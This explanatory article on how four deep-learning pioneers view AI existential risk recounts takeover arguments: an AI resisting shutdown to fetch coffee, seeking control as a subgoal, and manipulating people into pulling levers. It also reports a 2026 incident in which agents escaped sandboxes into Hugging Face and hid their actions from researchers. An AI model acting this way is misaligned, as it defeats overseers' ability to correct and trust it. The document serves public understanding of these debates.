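# Why Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Schmidhuber disagree about AI existential risk

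## Who are the four researchers, and where does each stand now?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber are computer scientists who worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, during long periods when most of their field thought it was a dead end. They now disagree about how dangerous AI could become. Hinton and Bengio warn that it could escape human control and might kill everyone. LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction. Schmidhuber expects machines to far surpass humans, but has told people not to be afraid.

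### The terms of the argument

A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Developers show the network examples, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this millions of times rather than writing out the rules the network will follow. The units usually form layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Early layers typically pick up simple patterns, such as the edge of a nose, and later layers combine them into a face.

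A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that learns by predicting text. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and take actions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made LLMs famous. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. For example, it might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Most agents today run on LLMs.

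Superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built one. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This includes a future in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as something of a joke, and it is a rough measure because one person may mean the next ten years and another the whole century.

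### Four careers

Hinton, who is British, built his group at the University of Toronto from 1987. His best-known contribution dates from 1986, when he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that a network trained by backpropagation develops useful internal features by itself. Backpropagation starts from the error at the network's output and works backwards, layer by layer, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error so that each can be adjusted to reduce it. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image recognition contest with a deep network, by a margin wide enough to persuade much of the field to adopt deep networks. He then spent ten years at Google, which he left in May 2023, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

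Bengio has worked at the University of Montreal since 1993 and founded Mila, the AI institute there. In 2003 he and his colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word in a sentence. It learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. So after training on a sentence about a cat in a bedroom, the network could make a sensible guess at the next word in a sentence about a dog in a kitchen. LLMs still turn words into numbers in this way. Bengio now also leads the scientific work of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI.

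LeCun, who is French, joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory in New Jersey, in 1988 and developed convolutional networks there for reading images. Such a network slides the same small pattern detector across the whole picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a "7" looks like in each corner. Banks soon used his networks to read cheques. He moved to New York University in 2003 and from 2013 built up AI research at Facebook, now Meta. He has since left to start AMI Labs in Paris. The company is building world models for industry, according to Constantin (2026), *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A world model is an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to actions.

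Schmidhuber comes from Munich and has directed IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995. He later took a second post at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, according to The Nomad Magazine's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. In 1997 he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published Long Short-Term Memory, or LSTM. Earlier networks that read a sequence step by step tended to lose track of much earlier steps, because the training signal faded as it travelled back through the sequence. An LSTM has memory cells that hold information and gates that learn when to store, use or discard it. Before the current generation of LLMs, LSTMs did much of the world's commercial speech recognition and machine translation.

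### Colleagues, friends and a rival

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have been close for most of their working lives. LeCun was Hinton's postdoc in Toronto before he went to Bell Labs. Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, and they co-wrote a well-known 1998 paper on reading documents with convolutional networks. From 2004 a small Canadian research programme led by Hinton brought all three together, when few other funders were interested in neural networks. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning.

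Their public split over risk came later. In 2022 Hinton and LeCun were still on the same side, telling the technology site VentureBeat that critics who thought deep learning had hit a wall were wrong. By the autumn of 2023 they were arguing about human extinction on social media. Around that time, LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about good friends who disagree on important things.

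Schmidhuber is outside this circle, and much of his contact with it has been about who deserves credit. When the other three published a survey of deep learning in *Nature* in 2015, he wrote a critique saying they had passed over earlier pioneers. Schmidhuber (2026) continues the argument in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, dating successful deep learning to 1965, when Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a working method for training networks with many layers. That was two decades before the backpropagation paper that made Hinton's name, though Hinton has never claimed to have invented backpropagation. Dates alone can't settle the dispute, because much of it is about whether credit belongs to whoever first published an idea or to whoever got it working and persuaded everyone else.

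### Positions in late 2026

Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, and he is the only one of the four with a much-quoted recent number. When Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the figure as unscientific, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and wasn't predicting anything specific. He compared it to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which you wouldn't board (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The number is probably best read as "high enough to act on". In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, but that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

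Several short deadlines linked to Hinton are easy to confuse. In September he said that the US Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. In October he gave perhaps one or two years for getting regulation and safety testing ready, and "a couple of years" for people to adapt. These are estimates of the time left to prepare, not dates for superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who shared a stage with Hinton in Toronto in November, made the starker forecast of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton's own message that evening was that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to make sure it stays under control.

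Hinton doesn't expect AI development to stop, and he doesn't want people to refuse the technology because of the risk. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October podcast, reports that he asked for something like the American approval system for medicines, in which a company must show independent assessors that its product is safe before selling it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's view that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Kennedy places him in what she calls the "slow it down, fast" camp.

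Bengio can sound more or less optimistic than Hinton, depending on the month. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. In September The Korea Times published an AFP interview with him, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The headline overstates his remark, which was that there is a reason companies are saying "we're losing control". He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and pointed out that AI agents shutting down a banking system would be bad enough. He wants treaties and institutions like those that govern nuclear weapons.

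The two interviews are compatible, since Bengio seems to believe both that a safe design may exist on paper and that the leading companies keep building something else. His hope for a technical fix sets him slightly apart from Hinton, who says no one knows how to keep control of AI. They are close on policy. In October both signed an open letter, backed by about 400 scientists, asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

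LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, the "zero concerns" quoted in the title referred to a recent run of incidents in which AI agents had got past their limits. Eleven days later, he argued in Seoul against calls to slow development. He said that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful AI can appear overnight because progress comes gradually and in many fields. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports him as saying that AI development, given proper safety standards, is safer than building jet aircraft.

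That condition about standards is part of LeCun's view, since he thinks AI can be dangerous when people engineer it badly and that they can learn to engineer it well. He doesn't deny that machines will one day surpass people, but he denies that this will happen soon and doubts that such machines will resemble today's LLMs.

Schmidhuber's position in 2026 is harder to establish because his clearest remarks about fear are older. Years before ChatGPT, he said that machines would become smarter than humans and that this was no reason to fear them. The title of Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence* gives much of his reasoning. In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber’s*, he expects AI to revolve around people in the near term, but says that in the long run "humans won't be able to follow" as AIs spread through the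 solar system, then the galaxy, then the rest of the visible universe.

Schmidhuber's September 2026 note is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own way of learning and then uses the better method to improve itself again. Kennedy reports that Hinton thinks AI is close to this stage, and she presents it as a line he doesn't want companies to cross without regulation and safety systems. Schmidhuber has been trying to achieve recursive self-improvement since his 1987 diploma thesis, and he calls learning to learn perhaps the most rewarding goal in machine learning. He thinks self-improving software has become practical, but that the full version will also need hardware that improves itself.

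Bengio, LeCun and Hinton's responses to one event show how little their disagreement can depend on the facts. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bengio cited the breach as an example of the central threat, AI systems acting on their own. LeCun said that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed-off test environments meant to contain them. Hinton similarly said that the agents' main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, but this alarms him because an AI with a goal may work out for itself that people are in the way. He noted that these agents had conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers.

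Hinton and Bengio are worried and the other two are not, but LeCun and Schmidhuber are calm for almost entirely different reasons. LeCun thinks people will stay in charge, and if he were convinced otherwise, he would have to start worrying. Schmidhuber would not, because he already expects the most capable AIs to move beyond human reach. He is reassured by his guess that such machines will mostly care about things other than us. He is closer to Hinton than to LeCun on how far AI will go. It is hard to see how people could remain in control of the long-run future he looks forward to, so it might even count as the bad outcome under the definition of existential risk given earlier, though he wouldn't describe it that way.

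| | Is superhuman AI coming? | How soon? | Could it end human control? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hinton** | Yes | Closer than he once believed; perhaps a year or two left to prepare | Yes, with a 10–20% chance that it wipes out humanity | Independent safety approval before release; international containment standards |
| **Bengio** | Likely enough to plan for now | No date in his September interview; action is urgent | Yes, with human extinction as the extreme case | Treaties and institutions; a safer design of AI; international containment standards |
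| **LeCun** | Eventually, but not through today's LLMs | Gradually, with no sudden leap | No, if people engineer it properly | Safety standards and better engineering; no slowdown |
| **Schmidhuber** | Yes | Self-improving software is practical now; the full version needs self-improving hardware | In the long run humans "won't be able to follow" (undated remark) | Keep working towards self-improving AI; no reason for fear (older remark) |

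## What did each say about AI risk before ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, neither Hinton nor Bengio was campaigning about human extinction, though both had said things consistent with their later warnings. By 2016, LeCun was publicly arguing with people who worried about it, using arguments close to the ones he uses now. Schmidhuber's views from this period are the least documented of the four.

### Two documents that almost anyone could sign

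On 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, announced an open letter about AI (Galef 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Hinton, LeCun and Bengio among its prominent signatories, along with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who now dismisses Hinton's extinction estimate. Schmidhuber isn't on that short list, but he may be among the more than 11,000 people who have signed.

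The signatures are weak evidence of what anyone thought about extinction, because the letter doesn't mention it. The signatories wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and the letter's firmest statement is that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". People could sign that whether they feared that AI might kill everyone or that it might crash a car.

Two years later the institute brought researchers to Asilomar, California, to agree on a set of principles. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber on the same panel, about whether human-level AI would come and what stood in its way. Hinton isn't among the listed attendees. According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of attendees supported it.

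The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) go further than the letter. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is roughly severity multiplied by likelihood, so someone who put the likelihood near zero could endorse the principle and do nothing. Principle 22 calls for strict control of AI that recursively improves itself, which Schmidhuber had by then been trying to build for thirty years.

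We know Bengio signed because he later explained why. LeCun and Schmidhuber took part in the conference, but that doesn't show whether they signed, and people who weren't there could add their names later. Schmidhuber had answered an online interviewer's questions about AI risk in 2011, so his lack of fear predates ChatGPT.

### Hinton at the Royal Society

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting on AI in London. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made him the best-known writer on AI takeover, also attended. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian overheard the two men talking and reported their conversation in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom also titled "The Doomsday Invention".

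Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI to arrive "no sooner than 2070". He also placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He didn't mention machines taking over. Bostrom asked why he did the research if he believed that, and Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton said it was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but he knew of no good track record of "less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

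In 2015 Hinton already doubted that people could control a machine smarter than they were. But he saw no reason to hurry, since he thought such a machine was at least 55 years away and he had a nearer abuse of AI to worry about.

### Bengio on misuse and a word he disliked

In *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, Bengio agreed with Conn (2017) that he hadn't thought much about AI safety before Asilomar. The discussions there left a strong impression on him, and he found Stuart Russell's technical proposals "pretty inspiring". Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, was by then the most prominent AI researcher warning about loss of control.

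Bengio objected to one word in the principle on value alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Under that principle, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals "can be assured to align with human values". He thought "assured" was too strong and would have preferred something like "we'll do our best". He said that some human values are innate, and that machines might not be able to learn them from data and philosophers might not be able to write them down. In 2017 this doubt made him want to soften the promise, but it didn't lead him to ask whether anyone should build such systems without that assurance. He draws a much harsher conclusion from the same doubt today.

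Bengio worried more about people misusing AI. He told Conn that one of the greatest dangers was that someone would use it irresponsibly, or maliciously for personal gain, and that a more equal world would be safer. A talk on military AI had alarmed him, and he had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. In 2018 he told MIT Technology Review that he disliked the idea of an AI race between countries. Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI* reproduces the passage.

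### LeCun's joke and a serious reply

LeCun's views are much easier to document, because he argued them on Facebook. In early 2016 he posted there that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely, and that any risk of one was still a few decades off. He argued that an AI could take over the world only if people made many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine that you can't turn off, and no brakes. If someone did build a malevolent general AI, he wrote, others could build a specialised AI just to destroy it. Given equal computing power, the specialised AI would win, because the general one would have to spend some of its computing power on taking over the world. He called this "checkmate", but he had put the whole post between mock computer tags that labelled it as not really serious.

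Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quoted LeCun's post in full and answered two of its claims. Luke Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of superintelligence. He saw no disagreement about timing, since he and Bostrom also thought the risk was decades away. But he said LeCun had misidentified the worry, because he knew of nobody who expected AI to be evil. He said the fear was that an AI would do harm as a side effect of pursuing an ordinary goal.

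Muehlhauser quoted Russell's mathematical version of this. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and a machine's objective covers only *k* of them, the machine will often push the others to extreme values when that improves its score even slightly. For a delivery robot scored only on speed, pedestrian safety is one of those other variables. The machine gives you what you asked for, as in the story of King Midas, and the problem gets worse as the machine gets better at its job.

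He ignored the AI-versus-AI plan, taking it for the joke. Three years later LeCun made the same proposal without the tags.

### The Facebook debate of September 2019

On 26 September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published a short opinion piece, "Don't Fear the Terminator", in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, who were violent primates. Female orangutans, by contrast, are clever but don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador also argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI never went through, so AI has no such instinct and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

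The two authors did accept other dangers, including AI weapons, lost jobs, wider inequality and "unknown unknowns". They even allowed that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but said the robots would stay under human command. They gave no separate argument for that last claim, which Hinton had doubted in London.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and in the argument that followed in the comments, Elliot Olds raised a point the article had skipped. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market has a reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Researchers call power and survival instrumental subgoals because an agent pursues them to achieve some other goal.

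Russell reduced the idea to a toy problem. A machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee, and a human nearby might switch it off with probability *p*. The machine also has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1, the machine's expected reward is 1 − *p* when it leaves the human alone and 1 when it presses the button. So it presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, without hatred, a survival instinct or any wish for power.

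LeCun said that he understood this perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligence and "ridiculously stupid" enough to leave out the safeguards. He gave five reasons for calm:

1. Once the coffee has arrived, the machine has no further reason to protect itself and you can turn it off.
2. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
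3. Its makers would keep a way to add new terms when it misbehaved, much as education and law shape people.
4. It would be open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than you are and can still kill you.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise it, would win "every time" if the two had similar computing power.

The first reason is irrelevant because Russell's machine does its harm before the coffee arrives, but the second does apply to the example. If the designers add a penalty *c* for harming people, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, and the machine leaves the human alone as long as *c* is bigger than *p*. Zador similarly doubted that attacking the human was the best plan, because humans might retaliate, and that risk also makes attacking less worthwhile. Neither man had found a mistake in Russell's toy problem, as Russell told Zador with some sarcasm. But real machines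 would face penalties and risks that the toy problem leaves out, so the question became whether designers could be relied on to get the penalties right.

LeCun thought they obviously could. Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but why would anyone be so stupid as to leave out the brakes? Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time, and gave the example of social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as an objective about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his case, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of a company finding a bad side effect and correcting it.

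By this stage they agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective, and concluded that objectives must be easy to change. He didn't believe anyone would accidentally build a machine that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. But Russell's coffee machine has a reason to prevent correction, because a new objective would stop it from getting the coffee, just as being switched off would. Facebook's software never resisted when engineers changed its objective, so its history offers little reassurance about a machine that could resist.

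LeCun came closest to answering when he said that engineers can alter a machine's objective directly, which they can't do with people. If an AI became clever enough to stop them, he added, an equally powerful AI could set its objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, a technique from Bengio's group in which one neural network produces fakes and a second tries to spot them. Bengio replied that networks used as judges tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a judge that never changes doesn't work, because the first network settles on a single kind of output. He thought such a scheme needed much more research before anyone could rely on it.

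LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody invented the corporation to endanger humanity, he said, but fossil fuel companies had outwitted everyone else in pursuit of profit. LeCun did not answer this directly, and he had undercut his claim in the same thread by calling the occasional failure to control corporations and governments a more immediate existential threat than AI.

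LeCun's argument about the technology of the day was stronger. He pointed out that almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without being able to invent new strategies. Programs could invent strategies in games, but the methods were far too inefficient for the real world. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design, he said, they were all "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell thought they could tell without a design that a more capable machine with the wrong objective would be a worse problem. LeCun's description of 2019 was fair, but it stopped being a reason for calm quite quickly. Within seven years, OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

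Bengio acted as moderator and agreed with parts of both cases. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. That is a big difference even if everyone accepts the number, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people equals eight million expected deaths.

He shared LeCun's dislike of Terminator stories and thought that dangerous machines were "not for tomorrow". But he found it hard "to completely deny" that future AI might foil attempts to control it, and said it wasn't too early to work on the problem. He liked Russell's idea of making an AI uncertain about what people want, so that it avoids actions that might hurt them. Neither Russell nor LeCun took up his other worry, which was how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash a dangerous AI out of stupidity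 or greed, even if safe AI is possible.

Russell had answered the article's main argument with his example of how a machine could harm people without any built-in drive to dominate. LeCun fell back on the claim that subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. Orangutans do show that an intelligent creature needn't seek power, but not that engineers will end up with a machine like that. LeCun never explained how to write safeguards that would hold against something smarter than the people who wrote them. But Russell had shown only that disaster was possible, not that it was likely. He also dismissed defensive robots with a joke about the American gun lobby. Bengio had to guess the argument behind it, which was that such robots would carry weapons and could have the wrong objectives themselves.

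### Who moved after 2022

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio were the first two names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported. Unlike the 2015 letter, the statement was hard to sign for anyone who thought extinction was far-fetched.

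LeCun's view has hardly changed. He used the analogies of a car with no brakes in 2016 and jet aircraft in Seoul in 2026 to make the same argument about competent engineering. His technical case against today's LLMs is newer, but it supports a conclusion he had already reached. Schmidhuber's view doesn't seem to have changed either.

Bengio changed his mind about how soon the danger might come and how seriously to take it, though he had never put a number on it. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled that he had known some of the safety arguments before ChatGPT but "didn't take it seriously". He may be a little hard on himself, since he had publicly defended some of those arguments against an old friend in 2019, although he hadn't made them his main work.

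Hinton's change of view is the easiest to measure, and it is mostly about timing. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, but he expected no AI before 2070. In January 2024 he cheerfully told students at the University of Chicago that he was going to "die before the end". In *Are We Doomed?*, Galchen (2024) writes that he seemed certain things would go terribly wrong, and soon. He now thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare.

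## Why did Geoffrey Hinton leave Google and start warning about AI?

Hinton retired from Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he was old enough to stop and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Earlier that year he had concluded that digital neural networks may learn in a better way than brains do, and he no longer believed that superhuman AI was decades away.

### Leaving Google

The New York Times broke the news on 1 May that Hinton had left Google. He told its reporter, Cade Metz, that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In a Twitter post the same day, which Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* reproduces, Hinton wrote that Metz had implied he left in order to criticise Google. He said he had actually left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. *Hinton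 Leaves Google With Regrets* reports that he also said Google had acted responsibly.

He gave a fuller explanation to Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, an interview that began ten minutes after the Times announced his departure. He called his reasons "complicated". He was finding technical work harder because it meant remembering so many fine details. He wanted to praise Google and thought his praise would be more credible if he no longer worked there. He had also noticed that he censored himself, which he thought inevitable inside an organisation even when nobody tells you what to say.

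A year after leaving Google, Hinton was still correcting accounts of why he left. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he said he had decided to retire at 75 anyway. He had become "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. Around March he talked to others who were frightened by it, including his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse, and they encouraged him to go public. So the threat was probably more a reason for speaking out than for retiring.

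The early accounts also differ on whether Hinton regretted his life's work. The Times reported that part of him did, but he told Lazarus that he didn't really have regrets. He said that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that until very recently the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote. He thought the decision might turn out to be unfortunate but had been wise when he made it.

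Hinton defended Google's conduct. He said the company had chatbots long before ChatGPT and acted responsibly by not releasing them, until Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI left it no choice. This is a generous view of a recent employer, and also a good reason not to rely on even responsible companies, since Google stayed cautious only while it was ahead.

### Mortal computers

Hinton told Lazarus that he had been shocked when PaLM, a large language model at Google, could explain why a joke was funny. But his thinking changed more because of his own research, which aimed to run LLMs on about 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of megawatts.

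Digital computers use so much power partly because they have to be exact, so that the same program does the same thing on any machine. Hinton wanted to give up that exactness and let a network learn on cheap analog hardware, where the strength of a connection might be a physical property of one particular component. No two of these devices would be quite alike, and each network would learn to use the quirks of its own device, so its weights would be useless on any other. In his December 2022 paper, "The Forward-Forward Algorithm", Hinton called this mortal computation, because what the network has learned dies with its hardware.

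Backpropagation doesn't suit such a machine. To work backwards from an error, you need to know exactly how each unit responded to its input, and on quirky analog hardware you don't. The paper's alternative runs the network forwards twice. On one run it receives real data, such as a picture of a 7 labelled "7", and on the other it receives false data, such as the same picture labelled "3". Each layer has its own score, which Hinton calls goodness and calculates by adding up the squares of the units' outputs. The layer adjusts its weights to push the score above a threshold for real data and below it for false data, so no error signal has to travel back through the other layers.

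This worked on small problems, though it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and often less accurate on new examples. Hinton presented the idea at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, within days of ChatGPT's release. VentureBeat reported him saying that "a completely different type of computer" was coming, though not for a few years, and would not replace digital ones. At this point he still thought mortality was acceptable in exchange for low power.

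### Why copies learn faster than people

Over the next few weeks he decided that the drawback was much more serious than he had thought. The weights of a digital network can run on any suitable machine, so developers can make many identical copies and give each one different data to learn from. Each copy calculates changes to its weights, and then every copy applies the average of those changes. If three copies calculate changes of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 for a certain weight, every copy changes it by +0.1. The copies remain identical, and each has learned from the data given to all of them.

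Averaging works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Two people's brains have no matching list of connections, so one person can't send their changes to the other. The speaker has to produce sentences, and the listener has to work out how to change their own brain so that they might have said them. Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), the abstract of a lecture Hinton gave that May, applies the same point to mortal computers. An older one can teach a younger one only by having the younger one imitate its outputs, which he calls "slow and painful".

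Hinton puts rough numbers on the difference. A sentence carries about 100 bits, according to Jason vs the Noise's *Insight / signal* (2026), a blog post about his ideas. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and Claude Shannon's classic estimate for English was about one bit per letter, so 100 is reasonable for a sentence of ordinary length. A large model may have a trillion weights. If a copy passes on just one bit about each weight, it sends a trillion bits:

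1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000,000 sentences

A person saying one sentence every five seconds, without sleep, would need nearly 1,600 years to say ten billion sentences. The copies exchange that much information each time they average their changes, which they do repeatedly during training.

The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much is learned. Many of the changes to a model's weights are noise or repeat one another, while a short sentence such as "germs cause disease" can reorganise much of what a listener already knows. Hinton also told Lazarus that when one agent learns something, all the others know it "instantly". That applies to copies in training, but developers usually freeze a chatbot's weights before releasing it, so what it picks up in your conversation doesn't reach every other copy. Still, even if Hinton's figure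 were a thousand times smaller, people would have to say ten million sentences to match it.

He had a second reason to think that digital networks might learn better than brains. For years he had tried to find a learning method that a brain could plausibly use and that worked as well as backpropagation. His methods worked on small networks but fell behind backpropagation as the networks grew. He began to suspect that backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does. In MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he says that AI models hold about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, with far fewer connections. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton has put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about one trillion. On those figures, GPT-4 stored about 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection.

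This is weaker evidence than the argument about copies. Failing to find the brain's learning method doesn't show that the method is bad. Many of our connections deal with seeing, moving and staying alive rather than remembering facts. Brains also need far less data. A child learns to talk after hearing some tens of millions of words, while LLMs are trained on trillions. Hinton has good reason to say that digital networks can gather more knowledge than any person, but that doesn't mean they also learn more from each example.

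Developers had been training networks by averaging across machines for about a decade, but Hinton had come to think this mattered more than he had realized. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he told Lazarus, he had believed that brains were better and that making networks more brain-like would improve them. When he gave up that belief, he also lost his reason for thinking there was plenty of time. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He now thought AI might pass human intelligence in 20 years, or in five.

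### Why a smarter machine might take control

A machine can know more than you without wanting anything from you, so Hinton needs another argument to show that superhuman AI would be dangerous, and he starts with subgoals. If you ask an agent to arrange a holiday, you want it to work out for itself that you need a flight and a hotel. Hinton argues that people will let agents set their own subgoals because this makes the agents much more useful. That was partly a forecast in 2023, and ordinary agents now do it.

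Hinton then makes the same argument about instrumental subgoals that Russell made to LeCun on Facebook in 2019. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, that the subgoal that worries him is to "get more control". He gave Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who drops a spoon, watches its mother pick it up, and drops it again. The baby is learning to control her because control will make it easier to get whatever it wants next.

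Hinton is right that control is useful for almost any goal, but that doesn't mean every agent will seek it. An agent booking a holiday has little to gain from taking over a power station, and trying would probably get it shut down. Its training may also have taught it to leave such things alone. Hinton's argument is strongest for agents that have large, long-running tasks, can see a way to gain control with little effort, and expect to get away with it.

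Hinton also has to explain why an intelligent machine would misunderstand us so badly. In September he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide to eliminate people. A really smart one, he told the Atlantic, would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and didn't mean for it to kill them (Ma reports the exchange). This concedes quite a lot to the optimists, since more intelligence makes the AI safer in this example. But Hinton adds that an AI can understand what we meant without making our well-being its main concern. He also thinks even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control away from us, because that would be the quickest way to get things done. That loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe even though nobody dies.

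Hinton doubts that we could simply unplug a dangerous AI, because somebody has to pull the plug and the machine could talk them out of it. He told a conference that it will have learned manipulation from Machiavelli and every novel ever written, and that even if it can't pull levers itself, it "can certainly get us to pull levers" (O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). An AI could plausibly persuade one person at one switch, but it is less certain that it could persuade thousands of people who know the danger and are watching each other, or who have a second AI to help them.

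Hinton has another argument that doesn't require any AI to reason its way to seeking power. Suppose there are several superhuman AIs and one starts making copies of itself. Whichever is best at copying itself will crowd out the others, as Omicron did with earlier variants of Covid, and he sees no reason why being nice to humans would help it win. The comparison with evolution works only if AIs control their own copying. Companies currently decide which models to run and how many copies to make, so selection favours models that companies and customers like. If agents could steal computing power and spread by themselves, his argument would be much stronger.

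Hinton finds little reassurance in past cases of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. His example from 2015, a baby controlling its mother, was still the only one he could offer Lazarus in 2023, and he pointed out that the gap in intelligence between mother and baby was small. More recently he has proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts towards us.

None of these steps is absurd or certain, and modest disagreements about them can lead to very different overall probabilities. Suppose the danger requires four steps: agents choose their own subgoals, some of them seek control, they get it, and the result is disastrous. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 24%, while someone who gives each step 30% arrives at less than 1%.

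### Hinton's probabilities

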